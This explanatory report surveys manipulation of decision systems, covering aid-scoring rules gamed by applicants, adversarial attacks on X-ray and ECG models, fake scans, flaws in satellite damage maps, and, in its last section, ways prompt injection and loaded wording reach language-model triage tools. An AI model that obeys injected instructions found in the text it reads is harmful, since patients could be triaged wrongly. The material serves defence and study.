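To use this theory, an institution needs to know what each change costs people. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight developed a model whose costs researchers can measure, and tested it in Kenya. They later revised the paper as *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023) and *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025).

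In the model, a person with features *x* receives a payment of *α* + *β*·*x*, where *β* lists the weights. Changing the features to *x*′ costs

½(*x*′ − *x*)ᵀ*C*(*x*′ − *x*),

where *C* is a matrix of costs. Because the cost is quadratic, each further change is more expensive than the last. The person chooses the *x*′ that gives the largest payment after costs. Setting the derivative to zero gives *β* = *C*(*x*′ − *x*), and therefore

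*x*′ = *x* + *C*⁻¹*β*.

For example, let the weights on two features be 1.0 and 0.5, and let *C* be diagonal with costs of 2 and 10. The person raises the first feature by 1.0 ÷ 2 = 0.5 and the second by 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.05. The score rises by 1.0 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525, and the total cost to the person is half that, 0.2625.

If manipulation is equally hard for everyone, every score rises by 0.525 and the ranking stays the same. A programme with a fixed number of places would choose the same people, and one with a fixed threshold could raise it by 0.525. Björkegren and colleagues simulate this case in an appendix dated August 2026 on the American Economic Association's website. They find that accuracy does not fall as manipulation gets easier, although people waste more effort on it.

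The ranking changes when some people can manipulate their features more easily than others. In the next table, a higher score means greater need. Ana's features are 1.5 and 1.0, and her costs are 2 and 10. Ben's features are 1.2 and 0.8, and his costs are half of Ana's.

| Weights | Ana, honest | Ana, after changes | Ben, honest | Ben, after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.53 | 1.60 | 2.65 |
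| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

Under the first rule, Ben overtakes Ana even though she needs the help more. Halving the weight on the feature that is easier to change puts Ana back ahead. Each of them can then gain only a quarter as much score from that feature, because people change it half as much and each unit of change counts half as much.

Ordinary regression chooses *α* and *β* to minimise the average of (*y* − *α* − *β*·*x*)² on honest data, where *y* is the correct payment. The strategy-robust method minimises the same error on the data it expects after people respond:

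(*y* − *α* − *β*·(*x* + *C*ᵢ⁻¹*β*))².

The institution doesn't know each applicant's costs *C*ᵢ, so the method averages over the range of costs found in a training group. The resulting rule fits unmanipulated data slightly worse and usually puts less weight on features that are easy to change.

Many companies instead wait for manipulation and then retrain the model on the new data. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a population in which half the people found it ten times as hard to manipulate their data as the other half did. An ordinary regression had an average squared error of 0.25 on honest data and about 4,200 once people manipulated their data in response. Retraining made the rule swing between relying heavily on the feature that was easiest to manipulate and nearly ignoring it, and after 1,000 rounds the error was still above 1,000. The strategy-robust rule had an error of 6.9. They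 chose the settings to make manipulation very damaging, so the example shows that retraining can fail but not how often it does.

### The experiment in Kenya

The researchers worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to recruit 1,557 smartphone owners in the city. Participants installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features of how they used their phones. The app imitated Kenyan lending apps, which use phone data to decide who gets a loan.

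To measure how costly each behaviour is to manipulate, the researchers randomly assigned participants a different offer each week. Participants were free to use their phones as usual in some weeks, while in others the app rewarded one behaviour, for example by paying 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every call received. The researchers estimated the cost from how much the behaviour changed. The table gives Björkegren and colleagues' estimates for some behaviours, along with the weekly change the model predicts for a reward of one cent per action.

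| Behaviour | Cost (cents per action squared) | Extra actions a week for one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Evening texts, sent or received | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls with people not in the contact list | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Different people who send texts | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texts were the easiest to change, probably because they are cheap. Calls made were easier to change than calls received, which require somebody else's help. Complex measures, such as day-to-day variation in the number of texts, were much harder to change than simple counts. Some of these estimates are rough. In a direct comparison, the estimated response for texts sent was 24.5 per cent of reward, with a standard error of 16.

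Between November 2019 and January 2020, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, or about $10, if it classified them as having a given characteristic, such as a high income. The payment depended on either a standard rule or a strategy-robust one, each using at most three behaviours. Some participants were told only this characteristic, while others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn.

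The standard income rule added 0.63 cents for each call made, subtracted 0.40 cents for each text sent and added 0.07 cents for each text received. The strategy-robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, but it subtracted only 0.11 cents for each text sent, ignored texts received and subtracted 0.12 cents for each evening text.

The next table shows the typical error, in dollars, between what the rule paid and what it should have paid, across all the targets.

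| | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Formula secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Formula disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Disclosure increased the standard rule's error by 23% and the strategy-robust rule's error by about 11%. Replacing a secret standard rule with a disclosed strategy-robust one increased error by 9.3%. The losses were 23% for the standard rule and about 8% for the strategy-robust rule in the 2020 version of the paper, and 17% and 6% in the 2023 version. The numbers depend on the analysis, but the strategy-robust rule loses less than half as much in every version.

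The advantage of the strategy-robust rule under disclosure was statistically significant across all targets together (*p* = 0.021), but not for income alone (*p* = 0.495). The income rule also predicted income poorly even without manipulation, because phone behaviour explained only about 3% of the variation in income among participants. Paying everyone the same amount would have increased the error on unmanipulated data by little more than 1%.

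The 2026 appendix gives further reasons for caution. Björkegren and colleagues chose targets partly because the two methods produced different rules for them, and they acknowledge that such targets may be unusually sensitive to manipulation. When they repeated the analysis without people who had earlier received rewards for the same behaviours, the strategy-robust rule still beat the standard rule when both were disclosed, by 12%. But the standard rule's error was higher when the formula was secret (5.12) than when it was disclosed (4.68), which would mean that disclosure did no harm, although the figure for the secret formula has a large standard error (0.45). The evidence that strategy-robust rules outperform standard rules once disclosed is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular amount of harm from disclosure.

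### From phone rewards to emergency aid

The Kenyan participants competed for small weekly payments averaging less than $4 under the disclosed rules. Several months of emergency cash would justify far more effort, including changes that no participant would have bothered to make in the experiment. The quadratic formula predicts how behaviour changes as rewards grow, but the experiment did not test it with rewards that large.

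Payments in Kenya also rose gradually with the score, which gave everybody a reason to raise theirs. Novissi and the ESI use thresholds, which give a strong incentive only to people near them. An estimate of how hard manipulation is for the average person may be a poor guide to how people near a threshold will behave.

The direction of manipulation matters too, because participants had to look rich to earn the income reward, while an aid applicant has to look poor. Most of the rewards used to measure how hard each behaviour was to manipulate paid people to do more of something. The rest, which penalised a behaviour, seemed to produce a weaker response. It might therefore be harder to look poor by using a phone less, although an applicant could move some calls to a second SIM card.

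The experiment tested only linear rules with a few features, whereas Novissi's model used about a thousand. Björkegren and colleagues extended the method to decision trees in the 2023 version but did not test those trees in the field. Their model also leaves out the risk of getting caught, which was part of the decision facing households in Georgia. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies the same omission and calls the missing factor audit risk.

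An agency facing an emergency can't spend months measuring costs, but rough estimates may be good enough. The researchers asked 171 people, including 13 specialists, to predict how Kenyans would respond to each reward. Their predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Even so, in a simulation of the disclosed income rule, using the predictions cut the expected error from $3.88 to $3.64, close to the $3.59 with measured costs. For intelligence, the predictions made almost no difference. This suggests an agency could gain something just by asking field staff which answers are easiest to change.

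### When the rule changes the costs

A decision rule can change how hard its inputs are to manipulate, so measurements made before a programme starts may not stay accurate. When American universities stopped requiring standardised tests during the Covid-19 pandemic, demand for test preparation fell and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. An aid rule based on phone records could similarly create a market for borrowed SIM cards.

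Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, model an institution that chooses one rule this year and another next year. The first rule determines a range of possible costs for next year's applicants. The institution picks the rule with the lowest total error over both years, assuming next year's costs will be the worst in that range.

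The simulation modelled university admissions using real distributions of test scores and extracurricular activities. The comparison rule ignored its own effect on future costs. The table gives average totals over two years, with 100 applicants a year.

| | Ignores effect on future costs | Allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 49.7 | 34.2 |
| Unqualified applicants who manipulated | 41.1 | 15.7 |
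| Qualified applicants who manipulated | 11.0 | 23.7 |

The rule that accounted for its effect on how hard manipulation would be later did slightly worse in the first year, with 26.8 wrong decisions compared with 25.9 for the other rule. In the second year it made 7.4 compared with 23.7, because its first-year choice had made manipulation harder. The size of this gain is uncertain because it depends on an assumption about how much a rule changes the difficulty of later manipulation. A real agency would need several rounds of data to estimate that effect.

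### The burden on honest applicants

The last row of the table shows that more than twice as many qualified applicants had to alter their features when the university used the more accurate rule. Alhanouti and colleagues count these cases as correct decisions because a qualified person got in, so the accuracy figures don't reflect that the applicant had to pay for tutoring or some other change that did not make them any more qualified.

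The aid programme that lowered its threshold from 50 to 45 has the same problem. The lower threshold works only if every deserving family between those scores can and will manipulate its score. If some families can take off only 2 points, perhaps because they know less about the rule or have no relative who can look after their livestock, those with true scores between 47 and 50 would lose their aid. A threshold of 48 would protect them, but families who can take off 5 points would then qualify with true scores of up to 53. No single threshold is right for both groups, and families who refuse to misreport anything do worst.

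Differences in how easily people can manipulate a decision rule therefore affect its fairness as well as its accuracy. In Kenya, people at the 90th percentile of manipulation ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th percentile. People who described their technology skills as advanced found it about 9% easier than others, but most of the variation could not be explained from the data. An agency could not correct for these differences by adjusting the scores of one visible group.

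Manipulation can occasionally improve targeting. If people in greater need find a behaviour easier to change, their response helps to identify them. For example, a programme might require a long wait in a queue, which is easier for a person without work than for somebody with a well-paid job. In simulations where people in greater need could change a behaviour more easily, Björkegren and colleagues found that the strategy-robust method put more weight on the behaviour that people could manipulate. In an emergency, though, the people in greatest need may be too ill to queue.

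### Randomised rules

Another option is to make the rule unpredictable. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) study an institution that announces several rules and the probability of using each, then draws one at random for every applicant.

Suppose aid is worth $100. One rule rejects applicants who report a motorcycle, and another rejects those who report a television. An applicant owns both, and concealing either one costs $60 in trouble and risk. If the applicant knows that only the motorcycle rule applies, concealing the motorcycle gains them $40. If one of the two rules is instead picked at random, with equal odds, concealing one item yields an expected $50 of aid but costs $60, and concealing both yields $100 but costs $120, so the applicant does better by reporting both. But if concealing each item costs only $40, the applicant gains by hiding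 both, and randomising between the rules does not deter concealment.

Geary and Gouk prove that the best randomised rule is never less accurate than the best fixed one. This follows from the definition, since the institution can always give one rule a probability of 100%. They also prove that randomising is strictly more accurate when the best fixed rule still makes mistakes after people respond and there are at least two equally accurate rules that no single pattern of manipulation can exploit fully.

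The second condition may be hard to meet, because two equally good measures of poverty or urgency are not always available. Randomisation also means that two people with identical records can receive different decisions. A charity with too few places might defend that as a lottery, but a hospital would struggle to tell a patient that a random draw had determined how urgently their chest pain was rated. Applicants who can reapply, as in Georgia, can keep trying until they draw a favourable rule.

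### Secrecy or disclosure

Secrecy reduced manipulation in Kenya. Participants who saw only the target often guessed wrongly about which behaviours the app rewarded. Across the behaviours that carried a reward or penalty, the average change was in the profitable direction only 38.5% of the time, compared with 75.4% when participants saw the formula. The strategy-robust method reduces the accuracy lost through disclosure, but a disclosed strategy-robust rule still had a larger error ($4.13) than a secret standard rule ($3.78).

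However, the experiment's conditions favoured secrecy. Each rule applied for a week, and the researchers never gave anyone the secret version of a target after showing them its formula. In real programmes, people can learn from earlier decisions and from each other, which is why Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is not a robust defence. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions for several months, then took $30,000 in one day. In Colombia, local officials learned the Sisbén formula through a government briefing.

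Secrecy can also hurt the people an institution wants to accept. Geary and Gouk describe work by Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues on the "price of opacity", the accuracy an institution loses when people have to guess the rule. Under certain assumptions, the loss is considerable. If the aid programme kept its threshold of 45 secret, a family with a true score of 48 would not know that it had to change anything, and might miss out while a better-informed family with the same score was accepted.

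Geary and Gouk also describe research in which the institution tries to limit gaming by choosing how much of its decision rule to reveal. An aid agency might publish the kinds of data it uses and the reasons for each decision, but keep the exact weights private. Applicants could then challenge an error, such as a record of a motorcycle they had already sold, without learning the easiest way to cross the threshold. They would, however, be less able to challenge the weights.

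For phone-based aid, the choice of features may matter as much as the choice between secrecy and disclosure. Aiken and colleagues' concern that people might game a rule based on phone spending fits the Kenyan finding that simple counts are easier to change than complex patterns. A rule based on a single spending figure is easy to explain, but applicants can also easily see what to change. Novissi's thousand features made the model harder to game, but a rejected applicant would also find its decision much harder to understand or contest.

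## Altering medical images, heart traces and satellite damage maps

Aid applicants can change their answers or their phone habits, but they have little control over what a hospital scanner or a satellite records. To manipulate an image or signal, an attacker has to alter the scene before the sensor records it, alter the file afterwards, or replace it with a fabricated one. These methods require different kinds of access, and some fool only the model while others also fool people.

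### Between the sensor and the model

An attacker who can access the file can change its pixels or voltages by amounts too small to see. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* describes malware that intercepts an input and alters it just before the model reads it, without changing the model. If the malware alters only the model's copy, the change doesn't have to be invisible, because the doctor still sees the original. A change to the copy in the hospital's archive has to escape notice, because the doctor sees that copy too.

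A physical pattern, such as a design painted on a roof, needs no access to any computer. However, the attacker can't choose the exact pixels, because they depend on the sensor's angle, the light and the distance. The pattern therefore has to work across many possible views. An attacker can simulate those views and search for the pattern *δ* that maximises

average over views *t* of *L*(*t*(*x*, *δ*), *y*),

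where *t*(*x*, *δ*) is the scene *x* with the pattern in it, as one view would record it, and *L* is the model's loss. Resolution limits what the pattern can contain. In a satellite image with pixels half a metre wide, a roof measuring 10 by 10 metres fills only 400 pixels, and any finer detail blurs together. The pattern would need blocks at least half a metre across, and it would have to be in place when the satellite passed over.

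A fabricated picture only has to look real, so the attacker needs no knowledge of the targeted model. They type a description into an image generator and send or post the result.

### Chest X-rays

Hospitals can use AI to sort X-rays so that radiologists read the most urgent first. If a perturbation made the model miss a collapsed lung, the X-ray would go to the bottom of the queue. A radiologist would still recognise the collapsed lung, but perhaps hours later.

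Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, attacked a model that sorts chest X-rays into Covid-19, other pneumonia and normal. They built it on DenseNet121, a common neural network design for reading X-rays, then trained it on 600 images and tested it on 150, 50 from each class. They used the fast gradient method to change each pixel by up to 2.1% of the full intensity range (*ε* = 0.021), which reduced accuracy from 89.3% to 62.0%. At *ε* = 0.3, accuracy was 34.7%, about the same as guessing among three classes.

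Many of the errors at the smallest budget were false alarms. The model labelled 24 of the 50 healthy patients as having non-Covid pneumonia, which would delay other patients in a real queue. It also gave that label to 13 of the 50 Covid-19 patients, whom a hospital might then fail to isolate.

The experiment doesn't show that clinical models are already failing in this way in routine use. Gabriel and Yusuf suggest they may be, because scanner calibration and image compression can change pixels by similar amounts, but those changes are not aimed at the model's weak points. The experiment may also understate what a determined attacker could do, because its attack took only one step.

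The researchers then tried some quick defences against the smallest perturbation. The undefended model scored 61.3% in this run, one image fewer than before.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 89.3% |
| Attack, no defence | 61.3% |
| Attack, then blurring | 34.7% |
| Attack, then a vote over five copies | 72.7% |

For the vote, the same model classified five shifted or flipped copies of each X-ray, and the most common answer was used. Shifting or flipping an image partly disrupts a perturbation computed for its original position, which probably explains the gain. An attacker who knew about the vote could look for a perturbation that worked on all five copies, so 72.7% is optimistic.

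Accuracy dropped to the level of guessing when the images were blurred, which is odd because the blur was mild, with a standard deviation of one pixel on an image 224 pixels wide. Gabriel and Yusuf conclude that blurring destroys the fine textures the model needs. But they give no accuracy for blurred images without an attack, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the perturbation, the blur or the way they applied it. They also tried five steps of adversarial training but give no accuracy for it. All these results come from one small model, so they are a poor guide to how well the same defences would work on a hospital's own system.

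Most attacks on X-ray models change pixels directly. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) instead explores using an image generator to make a plausible X-ray that the model gets wrong but a doctor should interpret the same way as the original. The pixel changes could be large, so a defence designed for small ones might not stop the attack.

### Heart traces

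An electrocardiogram (ECG) shows the heart's electrical activity as a line. Standard projected gradient descent adds square steps to this line that no heart would produce. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, solved this problem for the attacker by building smoothing into the search. In simplified form, the altered trace is

*x*′ = *x* + *K* ∗ *θ*,

where *θ* is a rough perturbation and *K* ∗ *θ* is the same perturbation after a filter has averaged each point with its neighbours. The attacker adjusts *θ* to make the smoothed version as damaging as possible. Smoothing a finished perturbation would weaken it, but this search allows for the smoothing from the start.

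Han and colleagues attacked a neural network that sorts heart recordings from a single pair of electrodes into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), other rhythms and noise. The network classified altered traces of normal rhythm as atrial fibrillation, and vice versa, with 100% confidence, though an expert clinician could not tell the altered traces from the originals. *ECGadv* (2019) reports a similar test in which cardiologists classified a shuffled set of 48 original and altered traces and gave every altered trace the same label as its original.

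One possible defence is an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks. At an attack strength of *ε* = 10, the smooth attack fooled a single network 74% of the time. An ordinary ensemble misread 31% of recordings at the same strength, and 16% even without an attack. But the networks tend to share weaknesses, so a stronger perturbation can fool them all.

*Decorrelative network architecture* tests two ways to train the members of an ensemble to fail differently. *Decorrelation* penalises a network during training if a linear formula can predict its internal features from those of another network. *Fourier partitioning* splits each trace into frequency bands and gives different bands to different networks. The table shows results for single-lead recordings under projected gradient descent attacks on the whole ensemble. The *ε* values are on the scale of these recordings, so they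 can't be compared with those for images. The last column gives the share of wrong answers that the ensemble flagged as uncertain, averaged over all possible uncertainty cut-offs.

| Ensemble | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, *ε* = 10 | Accuracy, *ε* = 50 | Errors flagged, *ε* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.8% | 66.8% | 2.8% | 15.9% |
| Decorrelation and partitioning | 85.6% | 59.0% | 5.6% | 68.3% |
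| Adversarial training | 83.4% | 78.6% | 53.3% | 22.8% |

Diversifying the networks did little to improve their accuracy under attack. At *ε* = 50, the ensemble still got nearly everything wrong, but its members disagreed more often. This disagreement flagged about two-thirds of the errors, and a hospital could send those cases to a cardiologist. Adversarial training preserved far more correct answers but flagged fewer of the remaining errors. On more detailed 12-lead recordings, it also reduced accuracy on unaltered traces from 80.3% to 58.4%.

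The attack was designed to make the networks wrong, without explicitly aiming to make them agree. An attacker who knew that disagreement triggered a human review could try to do both. Another could make the networks disagree so often that the cardiologists fell behind on reviews.

A defence for a monitored patient also has to work in real time. According to Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, randomised smoothing is too slow for this because it runs a model on many noisy copies of each input. They instead train a model to rely on the waves that make up a heartbeat and ignore artefacts in the recording. They report that this model is as robust as one using randomised smoothing but runs only once per trace.

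### Fabricated scans

Radiologists will usually read a slightly perturbed X-ray correctly, but a fabricated one can fool them too. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, summarises a study with 17 radiologists and 264 X-rays, half of them fake. When the radiologists were first asked to rate the technical quality of a set that included images made with ChatGPT, only seven of the 17 noticed that some were artificial, according to ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026). Once they knew, they told real from fake with 75% accuracy, and years of experience made no difference. Four large language models that can read images scored between 57% and 85% on the same task.

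Fakes from newer image generators are harder to detect. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, mixed 320 real X-rays of diseased chests with 1,280 fakes from two general-purpose models by OpenAI and Google. The models made half the fakes from a written description alone. For the other half, they also received a real X-ray of a healthy person and added the disease to it. Four radiologists, who did not know how many fakes there were, identified 56.1% of the fakes made from a description alone and 34.0% of those made from a real X-ray. They accepted 92.4% of the real images as real.

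The second kind of fake is more worrying for triage, because an attacker could use the same technique to add pneumonia to a healthy patient's own X-ray. But Wang and colleagues asked only whether each image was real. A doctor who also had the patient's earlier scans and symptoms might become suspicious. The radiologists also did better when they saw a fake they had missed next to a real X-ray of the same disease.

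Similar results exist for MRI. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two neuroradiologists labelled 19.3% of synthetic brain scans and 16.7% of real ones as synthetic, which is little better than guessing. The researchers made the scans to help predict how firm a tumour is, not to deceive.

Fake scans are now easy to create but harder to insert into a patient's record. Mickael Tordjman, who led the study of 17 radiologists, warned that hackers could break into a hospital network and insert synthetic images. This requires the same access as altering pixels in the archive, but a fabricated scan can also deceive a radiologist, which makes human review a weaker safeguard against it.

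### How AI grades building damage

After an earthquake or storm, relief organisations use satellite images to decide which neighbourhoods need help first. The standard method compares two images of the same place:

1. An analyst or a model outlines every building on an image from before the disaster.
2. Software aligns the image from after the disaster, so that each building occupies the same pixels in both.
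3. A neural network compares the two and estimates the probability of each damage level.
4. The map shows the most probable level for each building.

Many researchers train and test these networks on xBD, a collection of image pairs from 19 disasters with about 850,000 building outlines. *Neighbourhood Shortcuts in Building Damage Assessment from Very-High-Resolution Satellite Imagery* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces xBD's four-level damage scale.

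| Level | Typical signs |
|---|---|
| No damage | No sign of water, burns or structural damage |
| Minor damage | Missing parts of the roof, visible cracks, partial burning, or water around the building |
| Major damage | Partial collapse of a wall or roof, or water or mud on all sides |
| Destroyed | Complete collapse, scorching, or a covering of water or mud |

In an emergency, a recent "before" image is often missing. *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform from Microsoft's AI for Good Research Lab that needs only the "after" image and existing building outlines to map damage. The platform and its predecessors have supported the response to 31 disasters since early 2023, for partners such as the American Red Cross and the World Food Programme. After the 2023 wildfire in Lahaina, Hawaii, images became available at 9 am and the lab delivered its assessment by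 1 pm.

HASTE offers two methods. In one, an analyst marks some damaged and intact buildings on the image, and the platform trains a small model on that scene alone. The model labels every pixel, and each building receives the score

*d* = damaged pixels inside the outline ÷ all usable pixels inside the outline.

Suppose a building covers 400 pixels, the model labels 190 of them as damaged, and an agency counts a building as damaged if *d* is at least 50%. The building scores 47.5% and misses the threshold by ten pixels, or 2.5 square metres of roof if each pixel is half a metre wide. The other method uses a pretrained vision model to describe each building as a list of numbers. A simple linear classifier then learns from a few labelled buildings and scores the rest in seconds.

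Training a new model for every disaster makes an attack harder to prepare, because the model doesn't exist until an analyst has labelled the scene. But HASTE's code is open, and an attacker could practise on a substitute built with the same public tools. An attacker who could edit the building outlines would not need to alter the satellite image at all. HASTE takes these outlines from open datasets, and if one is missing or in the wrong place, the platform will ignore the building or analyse the wrong area.

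Even without interference, the maps can miss a lot of damage. An outside evaluation of the lab's map of the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey found that it correctly identified 94% of undamaged health facilities but only 43% of damaged ones. One cause is that rubble outside a building's outline doesn't count towards its score. After Hurricane Melissa in 2025, clouds hid 65,000 of the 110,000 buildings around Black River, Jamaica. Robinson and colleagues say the maps can help set priorities but can't replace checks on the ground.

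### Misaligned images and misleading neighbours

Methods that compare two images depend on good alignment. In *Optimizing Latent Representations for Robust Building Damage Assessment Onboard Earth Observation Satellites*, Goudemant and Francesconi (2026) shifted the "after" image sideways by known distances and measured how performance changed. Models without special training got worse quickly once the shift reached a few tens of pixels, about the size of a typical building. They still found buildings fairly well, because that relies mainly on the "before" image, but they graded the damage much less accurately.

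Those shifts are larger than some real ones. In images of the Turkish town of İslahiye, Guo and colleagues found an offset of up to 5 metres (10 pixels at their resolution) between the "after" image and the building outlines. Goudemant and Francesconi were designing a system to run on board a satellite, where positioning is less accurate. They found that training on randomly shifted pairs made the decline much more gradual and improved performance on well-aligned images.

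An attacker could exploit the same weakness without altering any pixels, by changing the few coordinates stored with a satellite image that set its position on the map. This would shift every building. An analyst who overlaid the outlines on the image would probably notice a large shift, but might attribute a small one to ordinary error.

The damage grade a model gives a building also depends partly on the building's surroundings. Damage tends to cluster, so a model can score well on a benchmark by giving a building the same grade as its neighbours. Guo and colleagues tested this by cutting out buildings and pasting them, with their pixels unchanged, onto empty ground in other neighbourhoods. They excluded floods, where the water around a building is part of the definition of damage.

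| Test | Share the models called damaged |
|---|---|
| Intact building moved among heavily damaged ones | 73–87% |
| Damaged building moved among intact ones | 11–23% |
| Empty site among heavily damaged buildings | 56–89% |

The ranges cover seven models. A comparison model given only the building and a narrow rim around it was almost unaffected by the move, classifying 4–5% of the moved intact buildings and 90–91% of the moved damaged ones as damaged. But it was less accurate overall, because the surroundings contain useful information. Guo and colleagues therefore combined existing models with two extra ones, including one trained on buildings with swapped surroundings. With this combination, the share of intact buildings misclassified as damaged because of a damaged neighbourhood fell by 40–69%, with no loss of overall accuracy.

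The problem also occurs in unaltered images. The nine models in the full study missed between a third and a half of damaged buildings that stood among mostly intact ones. Such buildings made up 10% of the damaged buildings in xBD's non-flood disasters, but 43% in İslahiye. Missile and artillery strikes can leave the same pattern, so a model that performs well on hurricanes may miss a single shelled house.

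An attacker could therefore change a building's grade by altering the area around it. But Guo and colleagues replaced the whole neighbourhood, a far larger change than a typical adversarial perturbation. Neither their study nor the one on misalignment tested an attack, so the results reveal weak points in damage maps but don't give an attack success rate or show how satellite poverty maps would respond. In Novissi, averaging wealth estimates across a whole canton probably gave some protection, since an attacker would have had to change the apparent wealth of entire settlements to move the average much.

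### A false picture of a broken bridge

Disrupting an emergency response takes much less effort with a fabricated photograph posted online than with an attack on a damage model. On the night of 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire in north-west England. It caused no reported damage, but a picture on social media appeared to show major damage to the Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster. According to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025), Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half for inspections. The suspected AI-generated picture delayed 32 passenger and freight services.

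People made that decision, and neither the news report nor the government's account mentions a model. The transport minister Lord Hendy told Parliament in a written answer that Network Rail had treated the picture like any unconfirmed report from the public (Parallel Parliament, *Railways*, 2025). Its protocol is to slow or stop trains and send staff to look, while others check cameras, sensors and drivers' reports. Staff therefore only had to think the picture might be genuine to slow or stop trains.

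A cautious organisation should stop the trains whenever

*p* × *H* > *D*,

where *p* is the probability that the report is true, *H* is the expected harm if trains keep running over a damaged bridge, and *D* is the cost of the delay. If *H* is 10,000 times *D*, stopping is the right choice whenever *p* is above 0.01%. A hoaxer can easily clear such a low bar, especially just after an earthquake, and making the picture more realistic adds little. Faster inspection reduces *D* and so limits the harm that each hoax can do. Ignoring such pictures would prevent the delays, but it would also mean ignoring a passer-by who had photographed a real crack.

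## Altering the text that language models use for triage

An attacker can alter the text that a language model reads just by typing, whereas altering a scan requires access to the file. Altered text can change a triage recommendation in two ways. First, irrelevant wording, such as an anxious tone, can shift the model's estimate of how ill a patient is even though the medical facts stay the same. Second, the text can contain an instruction that the model follows instead of treating it as information about the patient, which is called prompt injection. People often change a recommendation through their wording without meaning to, but injected instructions are almost always deliberate.

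### How text reaches a triage model

*From Triage to Discharge* (2026), a survey of language technology in emergency departments, describes the input to a conversational triage system as

*x*ₜ = (*c*, *v*, *h*ₜ, *I*),

where *c* is the patient's main complaint, *v* the vital signs, *h*ₜ the conversation up to turn *t*, and *I* the developer's instructions. The formula keeps these four items apart, but an LLM receives them as one stream of text. As Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, point out, LLMs have no formal way to tell instructions from data. Developers can label the parts and train a model to respect the labels, but nothing guarantees that it will.

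Both irrelevant wording and injected instructions can enter at several points.

| Where text enters | How irrelevant wording gets in | How an instruction gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's message | The patient sounds more or less worried | The patient types or pastes it |
| Notes and record fields | Staff describe similar patients differently | Someone writes it through a staff account or a connected system |
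| Retrieved documents | A guideline stresses some symptoms more than others | Someone plants a false update in the document collection |
| The user's own interface | A translation or summary tool rephrases the message | A malicious browser extension adds hidden text before the message is sent |

Some systems rely almost entirely on the patient's message. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026), for example, studies models that assign online messages to self-care, a scheduled visit, urgent review by a clinician or emergency referral.

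### Tone and gender

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, measured the effect of wording with 6,232 scenarios, 7,356 physician annotations and 226,191 model responses. They took cases from sources such as a medical forum on Reddit, cancer patients' questions and licensing exams, and had GPT-4o rewrite them in up to four ways. Two of the rewrites swapped or removed the patient's gender, after a filter excluded cases where gender might matter medically. The other two made the patient more emphatic, with words such as "really" and "very", or added hedges such as "maybe" and "a bit".

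Physicians and five LLMs answered three yes-or-no questions about the scenarios: whether the patient should manage at home, come in to be seen, and receive a medical resource such as a test or a referral. The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians who had read the original version. On the original scenarios, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. On the tone rewrites, accuracy was lower by an average of 10.9 percentage points for GPT-4o and 18.5 points for Qwen2.5-32B.

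Those drops are a poor measure of the effect of tone, because the researchers changed the tone only of texts that included a patient's own words, while the original scores also cover exam-style cases. The physicians also did worse on the tone rewrites. Their accuracy on tests and referrals was 84.5% when the patient sounded emphatic, compared with 92.1% across all the original cases.

A fairer analysis compares each rewrite with its original and uses only cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the four rewrites.

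| | Manage at home | Come in to be seen | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| GPT-4o | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |

The physicians' scores could hardly change in this analysis, because the researchers had removed the cases in which the physicians' majority view changed. The models' losses are more informative, and they vary widely. Qwen2.5-32B was almost as accurate as the physicians on the original cases but lost about 16 points on two of the three questions, so a model that scores well on ordinary text may still lose accuracy when the tone changes. All five models are now old, and newer ones may be more or less sensitive.

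The models mostly erred toward too much care. They recommended unnecessary visits and tests more often than the physicians did, and the rewrites often made these errors more common. In an emergency department, such errors lengthen the queue for other patients. But on the question of managing at home, some rewrites led Qwen2.5-32B to miss more patients who needed care.

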